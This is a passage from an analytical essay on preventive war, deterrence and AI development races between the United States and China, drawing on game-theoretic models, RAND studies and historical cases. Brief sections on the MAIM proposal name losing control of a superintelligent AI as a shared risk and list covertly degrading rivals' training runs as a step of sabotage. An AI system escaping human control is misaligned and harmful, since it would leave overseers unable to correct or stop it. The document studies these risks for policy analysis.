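Bargaining over the sources of power is harder still. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. A concession on advanced chips could raise the same fear. In Powell's analysis, states can usually trade such assets peacefully if each small concession changes the odds of victory only a little, but a single concession that changes the odds a lot risks war.

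### War when the gap is stable

Powell also describes wars that can occur without any change in the gap between states. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles a dispute with a rival state and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction rules must give 20% of the country's resources to the other faction. The two states are equally strong, and war would destroy a tenth of the disputed benefit. The government will accept no less than 67% of that benefit, while its rival will concede no more than 55%, so they fight. If victory raised the government's chance of staying in office only to 60%, it would accept just over 50%, and the two states could agree.

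A stable rivalry can also become too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He thought his government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment, though it did not start one. An analyst who looked only at relative capabilities would miss both motives, because they depend on what leaders stand to lose at home and what they are willing to spend.

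### Overtaking has no special status

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow also object that a foreseeable shift in power should bring gradual concessions, whether or not the two sides become equal along the way. They then ask when such a shift could still lead to war.

In their model, a war starts only if both states are willing to fight. The transition runs from time −1 to time 1, and the rising state overtakes the declining one at time 0. The declining state resists demands until a critical time, then gives in because its prospects no longer justify the cost of a war. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes that works through the model, gives this time as 1 − √(12C/γ) for a risk-neutral declining state, where C is that state's cost of war and γ is how fast its rival is gaining on it.

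If γ is 0.5 and C is 0.02, the declining state resists until time 0.31, well after the overtaking. If C is 0.08, it stops resisting at time −0.39, well before the overtaking. In both cases, its decision stays the same at the moment of overtaking.

In Kim and Morrow's model, faster growth makes the declining state resist for longer, but it also makes the rising state more willing to wait, since waiting will bring it more. Faster shifts are therefore not necessarily more dangerous. Fearon and Powell reach a different result because in their models the declining state can start a war alone, so the rising state's patience does not prevent war. Their assumption seems more realistic for a surprise attack on a weapons programme.

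Kim and Morrow's results depend on how the two states evaluate the risks of war as power shifts. In their calculations over typical values, the rising state is more willing to fight when it accepts more risk, dislikes the status quo more and expects lower costs. They also find that a more risk-averse declining state resists for longer over most of the range. *War and Power* repeats the calculation with a different but equally reasonable curve for the value of each outcome, and finds the opposite over most of the range. A forecaster could therefore know that a leader dislikes risk and still not know whether this makes war more or less likely.

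Kim and Morrow's statistical analysis also led them to count allies' support as part of a state's capabilities. Declining states often seek allies, so a rising rival may overtake them later than a comparison of the two countries' own resources suggests.

Kim and Morrow accept that the model has a limit. They argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so power shifts cause small wars, which then grow when other great powers join in. The First World War began when Austria declared war on Serbia. Even someone who had forecast that declaration could not have predicted a world war without also knowing about the alliances and disputes that drew in the other powers.

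### Preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

The same reasoning applies to AI if leaders expect it to change the balance of power quickly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to preventive war. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The paper sets out the variables that create pressure for such a war and works through three scenarios.

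Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the findings in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the odds of preventive attack depend heavily on leaders' beliefs about advanced AI. Four beliefs raise them, and each has a place in the war condition:

- **Explosive economic growth.** A rival whose economy is about to grow very quickly will have far more to spend on its forces, which raises p2.
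- **Decisive military advantages.** If AGI would let a rival win almost any war, p2 is close to 1, whatever the two states' capabilities are today.
- **Rapid change.** A fast transition packs the whole shift into one period and leaves no time for the small adjustments that keep a slow shift peaceful.
- **A durable first-mover lead.** If the laggard expects to catch up soon, it has less to lose by waiting, although the leader could still use a short lead to start a war.

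Leaders' confidence in these beliefs also matters. In the second case above, the two states are evenly matched and war costs are 0.5. If success in AI would raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.7, the declining state's leaders must be about 81% confident that the rival's programme will succeed for an attack to be rational. If success would guarantee the rival victory, 32% confidence is enough. Leaders who expect AI to give a decisive strategic advantage could therefore rationally attack a programme that they think will probably fail.

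Burdette and Demelash nevertheless judge the probability of war to be low. They think a preventive war is more likely when a state tries to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it tries to stop a rival from gaining one. The war condition may explain why. Suppose a monopoly leaves the rival with a 20% chance of winning, and catching up would return it to 50%. The left side of the condition is then 0.25, almost twice the 0.13 for a state that is level with its rival when the rival is about to rise to 70%. The holder of the monopoly would also know what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent one would have to guess. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

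*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Neither this view nor Burdette and Demelash's follows from the present gap in capabilities. The disagreement probably depends mainly on how large and sudden a shift in power each expects, and how destructive they think a war would be.

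Clark argues that government advisers who persuade officials that AI will soon transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but that keeping quiet would leave the officials unprepared. A briefing could therefore raise the danger without any change in either state's chips or models.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also see danger in the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict without slowing the industry's progress. In terms of the war condition, a rival has less to gain from attacking a state that can ride out the attack. The resilient state may also fear a rival's lead less, if resilience limits what the rival could do with that lead. Mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal for deterrence through the threat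 of sabotage, relies instead on rivals being able to disrupt each other's programmes.

### The difficulty of observing an expected shift

Analysts can see at least part of the present gap in budgets and equipment, but they can only forecast an expected shift. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state is declining and their fear of the consequences. The strength of the motive also depends on leaders' attitude to risk, the military's influence and domestic politics. An analyst who estimates the shift correctly could still mispredict a state's behavior if its leaders estimate the shift differently.

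Small errors can reverse the prediction. With war costs of 0.5 and the other numbers used above, the tipping point for p2 is 0.66. An intelligence estimate that put p2 between 0.60 and 0.70 would be very precise for a future war, but it would be consistent with both peace and war. Estimates of how AI will affect military power are surely much less precise.

The effect of uncertainty on leaders is also unclear. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the abstract of a paper on geopolitical risks in a race to AGI, suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a vague and distant danger. In the simple model, leaders are neutral about risk, so only the expected shift matters. Real leaders are not all neutral, so the forecaster again needs to know their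 preferences.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on which shifts in power are large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war. Many of the fastest shifts come from weapons programmes, which governments choose to start. If a rival can see a programme, its threat to attack may persuade the government not to go ahead. When programmes can be hidden, the rival may miss one or attack over one that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Military AI programmes are likely to be hard to identify, because the same data centre can train a commercial product or a military system.

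Past cases give the account some support, but they also show that it is incomplete. The historian Taylor, whom Fearon cites, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon accepts that fear of Russian growth made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in 1914, but he doubts that the preventive motive alone produced the war, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Russia did not attack Germany in the 1870s and 1880s, even though its economy was declining relative to Germany's.

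Dong Sun Lee examined fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries and argues that the declining state's military strategy largely determines whether war follows. The state may plan to win by rapid movement (a manoeuvre strategy) or by wearing its enemy down (an attrition strategy). Strategy probably matters because leaders who count on a quick victory expect smaller losses from war. It is a useful variable for forecasters because war plans and the design of armed forces leave some evidence before a war starts. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that a government has a plan to disable a rival's data centres quickly and believes it would work.

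Researchers can argue in a circle about expected decline, as they can about satisfaction, if they infer from an attack that the attacker must have feared the future. A fair test would need documents written before the outcome and cases of governments that expected to decline but did not attack. Those cases are harder to find because historians write far more about decisions that led to war.

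## Whether being level makes rivals cautious or hasty

The preventive war account concerns rivals whose relative power is about to change, so it explains less about two states that are level and expect to stay that way. Deterrence theorists generally expect such rivals to be cautious, because neither can attack without great risk to itself. But people who model technology races often expect them to be hasty, because taking slightly less care can decide who wins a close race.

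### Why equal power might prevent war

Balance-of-power theorists expect parity to keep the peace because an evenly matched attacker is too likely to lose. Suppose a state values winning a war at 100, losing at −100, and the damage from fighting at −10 whoever wins. If the two sides are level, the attacker can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −10, so it is better off at peace. A state with an 80% chance of winning can expect 50, so it gains by attacking. The theory assumes that all great powers want to survive and weigh gains and losses in much the same way, so a forecaster who accepts it can mostly ignore individual leaders.

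The prediction changes if they don't. A dissatisfied challenger might value victory at 200 and put its loss from defeat at only 50, since it has little stake in the present order. It would then expect 65 from the same even fight. Power transition theorists can therefore accept the balance-of-power view of the odds at parity and still expect war, because they make a different assumption about what the challenger wants.

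Other countries also affect the calculation. Shifrinson (2018), in *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security*, argues that analysts overstate the threat of Chinese predation on the United States. China has other strong states nearby to worry about, so it has reason to avoid preying on the United States and may even gain from cooperating with it over the long term. In Shifrinson's account, a rising state considers how useful a declining one could be against other threats, which depends partly on how close the declining state is to them. Britain after 1945, for example, was losing strength but could still have helped either the United States or the Soviet Union against the other.

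This argument uses capabilities and geography, without a theory of what Chinese leaders want. But the forecaster must measure the neighbours' capabilities as well as the gap between the two states. The argument is weaker if Beijing sees those neighbours as part of an American coalition. Japan and South Korea host American forces, so Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States is the main reason their neighbourhood is dangerous. Shifrinson also found it interesting that China had kept its nuclear force small when it could have built a much larger one. China has expanded that force quickly since 2018, so this example of restraint is now weaker evidence.

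### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons seem to make the case for caution much stronger. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, usually because some of its missiles are on submarines or mobile launchers. Once both sides have one, the ratio between their arsenals matters little. A country with 3,000 warheads gains almost nothing from its advantage if 100 enemy warheads would survive its attack. Shifrinson treats Robert Jervis's 1989 book on the nuclear revolution as the standard statement of this view. Jervis thought that such weapons had changed how states behave. Peace then depends on mutual vulnerability, which can exist between very unequal states.

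In work published around 1990, Jacek Kugler, Organski's co-author, and the game theorist Frank Zagare argued that nuclear weapons make war more destructive but do not remove the danger of parity. Deterrence could still fail if a challenger was dissatisfied with the status quo and willing to take risks.

With the earlier numbers, this could happen if the attacker would lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. Even the dissatisfied challenger, which expects to gain 65 from a conventional war, would stay at peace if retaliation were certain. But it may doubt that a government would retaliate once its own cities were at risk, since doing so might only bring more destruction on itself. The challenger will attack if it puts the chance of retaliation below 6.5%. A level state with ordinary preferences would not attack even if it thought retaliation impossible, because it expects to lose 10 from the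 conventional war alone.

Few governments would accept a 6% chance of national destruction for such a prize, so Kugler and Zagare's argument probably applies only to unusual leaders or to crises in which leaders badly misjudge each other. However, forecasters can't use warhead counts to rule out such leaders.

The Cold War does not settle the dispute. Deterrence theorists can point out that two hostile superpowers with comparable arsenals never fought each other directly. Power transition theorists can reply that the dangerous kind of parity never arrived, because the Soviet economy never came close to the American one. The Soviet Union did, however, overtake the United States on the Composite Index. The Cold War is also the only rivalry of this kind to examine.

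### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the idea of mutual vulnerability to AI development. They propose a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They think the great powers are already in this situation because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt.

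The threat is meant to stop a state from racing to superintelligence in order to gain a monopoly on power. Such a race endangers its rivals in two ways. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, the rivals may be at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to act before either happens, and they describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the developer's staff, devices and communications.
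2. Insiders or hackers covertly degrade training runs, so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Openly hostile cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other physical weapons destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that expects this response has little reason to begin a bid it cannot finish. It could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

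MAIM links two kinds of restraint that the nuclear debate mostly treats separately. A government holds back its AI development because it doubts that its rival would hold back from attacking. MAIM also doesn't require parity in AI. A country two years behind in AI could still deter the leading country if it had good enough hackers or missiles, so an analyst who measured only the AI gap would miss the capability that deterrence depends on.

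Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the regime to last without deliberate upkeep. During the Cold War, both superpowers recognised that missile defences could upset deterrence, and limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings against fortifying large data centres. They also want states to tell each other how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections, because they could report whether a project broke the rules without revealing its code.

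Leaders' preferences still matter in this account. Some people in the Cold War said "better dead than red", meaning that defeat by a communist rival would be worse than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who think this way about AI could accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of it. They report that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project, put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Two governments with identical technology could differ that much in the risk they accept, and so respond very differently to the same threat of sabotage.

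### What the threat of sabotage assumes

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that MAIM's threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a saboteur needs to disable only the most dangerous project, and that hackers could do this without missiles. The strength of that answer depends on how concentrated AI development is. If a rival can move its work to another data centre within weeks, sabotage causes only a short delay.

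Covert sabotage also has a drawback as a deterrent. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not learn that its rival is willing to attack. The saboteur may have to act more openly to make its threat believable, and open attacks are more likely to provoke retaliation.

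Detection is probably the weakest part of the proposal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to reliably observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Even good intelligence can be a poor basis for an attack if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose one in twenty of a rival's large AI projects is such a bid, and analysts flag 90% of real bids and 5% of harmless projects. In 2,000 assessments, they would flag 90 of the 100 real bids and 95 of the 1,900 harmless projects, so slightly more than half of their alarms would be false.

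Mazarr thinks that waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. The deterrent therefore has to work early, when the evidence is weakest and no clear threshold separates a normal advance from a bid for dominance. Mazarr and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which they expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia and misread what it sees.

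Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence gets the Cold War backwards. Peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM rests on each side's readiness to strike first. He would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and to make themselves less vulnerable by dispersing data centres, hardening critical infrastructure and preparing to keep operating during disruption. They would also keep investing in AI, so that neither fell decisively behind, and improve their intelligence about each other's progress.

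This dispute rests on a disagreement about how AI will develop. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises MAIM's first premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one state absolute power. If he is right, states have less reason to sabotage a rival's progress. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so leaders who wrongly expected a sudden breakthrough could still attack.

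### Why a close race can reduce safety

A government that has no thought of war may still neglect safety to finish a technology first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

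A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how strongly the team prefers its own success to a rival's. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone's capabilities are public, the gap between the two best teams determines how careful the leader can be. Call the gap g and the leader's safety level s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − g, and it can then expect about s − g. It will accept defeat only if s(1 − e) is at least s − g, which simplifies to:

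**s ≤ g/e**

The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to 1. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. Widening the gap to 0.6 cuts the risk to 25%. In this model, the risk is highest when the teams are exactly level, because the leader then takes no precautions.

But enmity matters just as much as the gap. If the gap stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, so someone who knew only the gap could not say whether the risk was 75% or zero.

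The model's best-known result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capabilities (even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
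| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that does not know its position cannot tell whether it needs to cut corners. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk. Risk falls when capability differs more between teams, because cutting safety slightly is then less likely to change who wins. More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does.

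These results depend on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. Their model has a parameter, decisiveness, for how reliably better performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.5, a state wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 2 and 99% of the time if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises a state's odds of winning by more.

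Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are published, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a narrow lead almost guarantees victory. The advice to keep progress secret therefore looks doubtful for many races, although Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge still holds for highly decisive ones.

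Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also produce haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped put speed ahead of safety in the atomic bomb project. Einstein, who had supported the effort, later told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The United States was far ahead, but its decision makers acted as they might have in a close race.

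### When the laggard is more dangerous

Drawing level can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the rivals' enmity and the laggard's capability. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so closing the gap increases the danger. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, it will cut corners while behind to gamble for an advantage, so catching up makes the race safer.

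A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. For the laggard, a win is worth 0, a loss −e, where e is its enmity, and a disaster −1. If it waits, it will certainly lose, so waiting is worth −e. If it deploys a crude version now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. This gamble is worth −0.2 − 0.5e, which beats waiting only if enmity is above 0.4. If the laggard is so far behind that it has only a 5% chance of winning, enmity has to exceed 0.8. A hostile laggard with a fair chance will therefore gamble, but one that draws level may no longer need to, because it can then hope to win with a safer version.

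Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. If states are holding back because the most powerful version of a technology is too dangerous, making it somewhat safer may lead them to use it. The extra use can cancel part of the benefit or even raise total risk.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue another kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap in capabilities is neither too small nor too large. Relative capabilities therefore help to predict restraint in this model, but the danger does not simply rise or fall with the gap.

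### When cooperation survives in RAND's game models

RAND recently published two game models of US-China competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of disaster.

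When both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x and the hasty country's rises to 1 − x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

Suppose being first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and the cautious country would still be first 20% of the time. The left side is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 3, mutual caution is stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the other faces the risk anyway and can improve its chance of being first only by accelerating too.

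Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until someone develops AGI. Let p be the chance that nobody does so in a given round. If each country commits to one strategy for the whole race, mutual caution is stable when:

**((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F**

Here C is a country's benefit from ordinary AI progress in a round when both countries are cautious, and F is its benefit if it accelerates alone. With c at 1, the expression in square brackets is 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C needs to exceed F by only about 0.09. At a 50% chance the gap must be 0.8, and at an 80% chance it must be 3.2. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer, even if the two countries stay exactly level.

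Cooperation can also survive if the countries can punish each other. Suppose both agree to be cautious but will accelerate permanently once either one breaks the agreement. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as mutual caution benefits the countries more than mutual acceleration in the rounds before AGI arrives. Each country must be able to detect the other's cheating, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

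Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In Root's model, the United States and China would get the highest economic growth from cooperating, but in a single round both choose to sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when the model includes cumulative shared risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

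Repeated play can support restraint in one model and intensifies competition in the other. Neither model is a forecast, because analysts choose the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also list assumptions that could change their results, including equal payoffs for both countries and complete information. In both models, however, restraint depends on how governments weigh shared dangers against the rewards of being ahead.

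### A race between two level states

In a simple model, two equally capable states can each hold back or race. If both hold back, they share the benefits of AI and each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins 1 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either or both race, there is also a 10% chance of a disaster in which each state loses D, so each state's expected loss is 0.1D.

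| What the two states do | Payoff if D = 4 | Payoff if D = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One races alone | 0.6 for the racer, −0.4 for the other | 0.2 for the racer, −0.8 for the other |
| Both race | 0.1 each | −0.3 each |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, holding back is worth 0.5 to it and racing is worth 1 − 0.1D, where D is how many times worse a disaster is than winning is good. The state therefore races if D is below 5 and holds back if D is above 5. For example, racing is worth 0.6 at D = 4 but only 0.2 at D = 8.

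A state that expects its rival to race should race at either value of D. Racing gets it 0.1 instead of −0.4 at D = 4, and −0.3 instead of −0.8 at D = 8. Leaders who greatly fear a disaster may therefore race if they do not trust the other side to hold back.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability t that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 0.5t − 0.1D(1 − t), and racing is worth t + 0.5(1 − t) − 0.1D. Holding back is the better choice when:

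**t > 5/D**

At D = 8, the leader must be more than 62.5% confident that the rival will show restraint. At D = 20, the threshold is 25%, and at D = 4, no amount of trust is enough. The rival's leaders make the same calculation, so each side must also consider how much the other fears a disaster and how much it trusts its rival.

The capability gap is zero in all of these cases, so an analyst who measured it perfectly would still not know whether to expect mutual restraint or a race. Like the costs of war, D depends partly on how leaders value the losses. The 10% risk is also an estimate, and if leaders put it at 5%, mutual restraint would be stable only if D were above 10. Any forecast must therefore include what American and Chinese leaders think about such disasters.

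A capability gap would still change how much each state must fear disaster before it holds back. Suppose the leader would get 0.8 of the benefits and the laggard 0.2 if both held back, while either could win everything by racing alone. The leader would then hold back if D was above 2, but the laggard would do so only if D was above 8. When the states are level, both need D to be above 5. If both sides fear disaster equally, parity therefore makes mutual restraint easier in this game, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that it removes all safety. The results differ because a laggard in this game can always win by racing alone, while in their model a laggard that is far enough behind cannot win by cutting corners.

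### Building a weapon and using it

A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, separates the decision to build a weapon from the decision to use it. Suppose building nuclear weapons costs 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. The state that builds alone gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. So each state is better off building, whatever the other does. Once both have the weapons, though, each is better off not using them, because using them would invite destruction.

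Two evenly matched states can therefore be hasty about development while being cautious about attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union were. Deterrence theory mainly predicts whether states will refrain from attack, and race models predict how much restraint they will show in development. So a long peace between nuclear powers is no evidence that they will slow down their AI programmes, and a reckless AI race would not refute the claim that secure retaliation prevents war.

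The two kinds of restraint can still affect each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might reveal the location of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence effective enough to block retaliation. A race that led to such a capability could remove the mutual vulnerability that had kept both sides from attacking. Even the prospect of this could give the state about to lose its deterrent a motive for preventive war.

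## The view that leaders' preferences and beliefs must be modelled

The models of a race between level states need two quantities that no index of capabilities contains: how much leaders fear a disaster and how far they trust the other side. Scholars who take the leader-centred view think the same is true of restraint in general. They argue in three steps:

1. The people who might lead a state differ in their goals, in the risks they will accept and in what they believe about rivals.
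2. At least some of them have real discretion, because neither the international situation nor domestic politics leaves them only one workable choice.
3. Two states, or one state at two different times, can therefore face the same capability gap and choose differently.

The dispute is about how much discretion leaders have, since hardly anyone denies that they differ. If hawks and doves had to do the same things once in office, a forecaster could ignore their differences. Useful evidence therefore has to show that changing the leaders changes what the state does while its relative capabilities stay roughly the same.

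### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s American officials knew that China was working on a nuclear weapon. John F. Kennedy was president until his assassination in November 1963, and Lyndon B. Johnson was president when China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The capability gap between the two countries changed little over this period, so the case comes close to changing the leader while holding the gap constant.

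The political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2022), summarising her book *All Options on the Table*, explains that she measured each president's beliefs using evidence from before he took office, such as letters, diaries and student theses. In his Harvard thesis on the Munich agreement, Kennedy criticised Britain for recognising the Nazi threat too slowly. From this and other material, Whitlark concludes that he feared the spread of nuclear weapons and doubted that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed China. She would expect a president with these beliefs to consider destroying the Chinese nuclear programme.

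According to Volpe (2018) in *Article Review 91*, Whitlark distinguishes considering force from using it. A leader considers force when he assigns part of the national security apparatus to work on it and asks for feasibility studies. He leaves force aside only if he believes both that nuclear weapons generally make states cautious and that the United States can deter this particular adversary. Kennedy held neither belief. Whitlark classes Johnson as a weak optimist, with fairly unsophisticated views on foreign affairs, who did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack.

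According to the National Security Archive (2001), Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Johnson decided against preventive action as the Chinese test approached.

The contrast is less clear than it first looks. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, reports that Johnson's top aides agonised over a strike in early 1964 and that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied military options, and officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it wasn't interested. Volpe adds that Johnson inherited studies Kennedy had ordered, so he didn't need to request his own. He may have read them and decided it was too late to stop China. After China's nuclear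 test, Johnson appointed a committee of outside advisers, which listed an attack on China's nuclear capability among its options. Whitlark doesn't count this as consideration of an attack because the members were outside government.

Relative capabilities could also explain Johnson's decision. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes an American study which concluded that a Chinese bomb would place no new military restrictions on the United States in Asia. The study recommended no change of policy because even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic asymmetry between the two countries. If that reasoning persuaded Johnson, he held back because the gap in capabilities was so large. This would fit the preventive war account, since a few Chinese bombs would barely have changed either side's chance of winning.

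Neither president attacked, so a forecaster who had used capabilities alone to predict this would have been right. Whitlark's comparison is still good evidence that beliefs affect which options a leader studies. Kennedy died before he had to choose, and nobody knows whether he would have gone further.

Volpe also doubts that optimism can explain why preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are so rare, because few American officials have been optimists. The George H. W. Bush administration included well-known pessimists such as Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz. Yet its senior officials insisted on ruling out force against North Korea, because merely discussing it might have damaged their diplomacy.

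### What changes when a leader dies or a different kind of leader takes office

A state that expects trouble may choose a tougher leader, so a researcher who simply compares tough and mild leaders can mistake the effect of the danger for the effect of the leader. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss*, avoid this problem by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones, since chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had to catch a train.

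Jones and Olken found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired a gun or set off a bomb, and 59 leaders died. Jones and Olken compared each country's wars in the year before the attempt with those in the year after.

| Before the attempt | Effect of the leader's death, compared with survival | p-value (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| No war | No detectable effect on whether one begins | Not significant |
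| Conflict with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year (from 1946) | 33 percentage points more likely to intensify | 0.05 and 0.13 |
| War with over 1,000 battle deaths (from 1875) | 25 percentage points less likely to continue | 0.08 and 0.13 |

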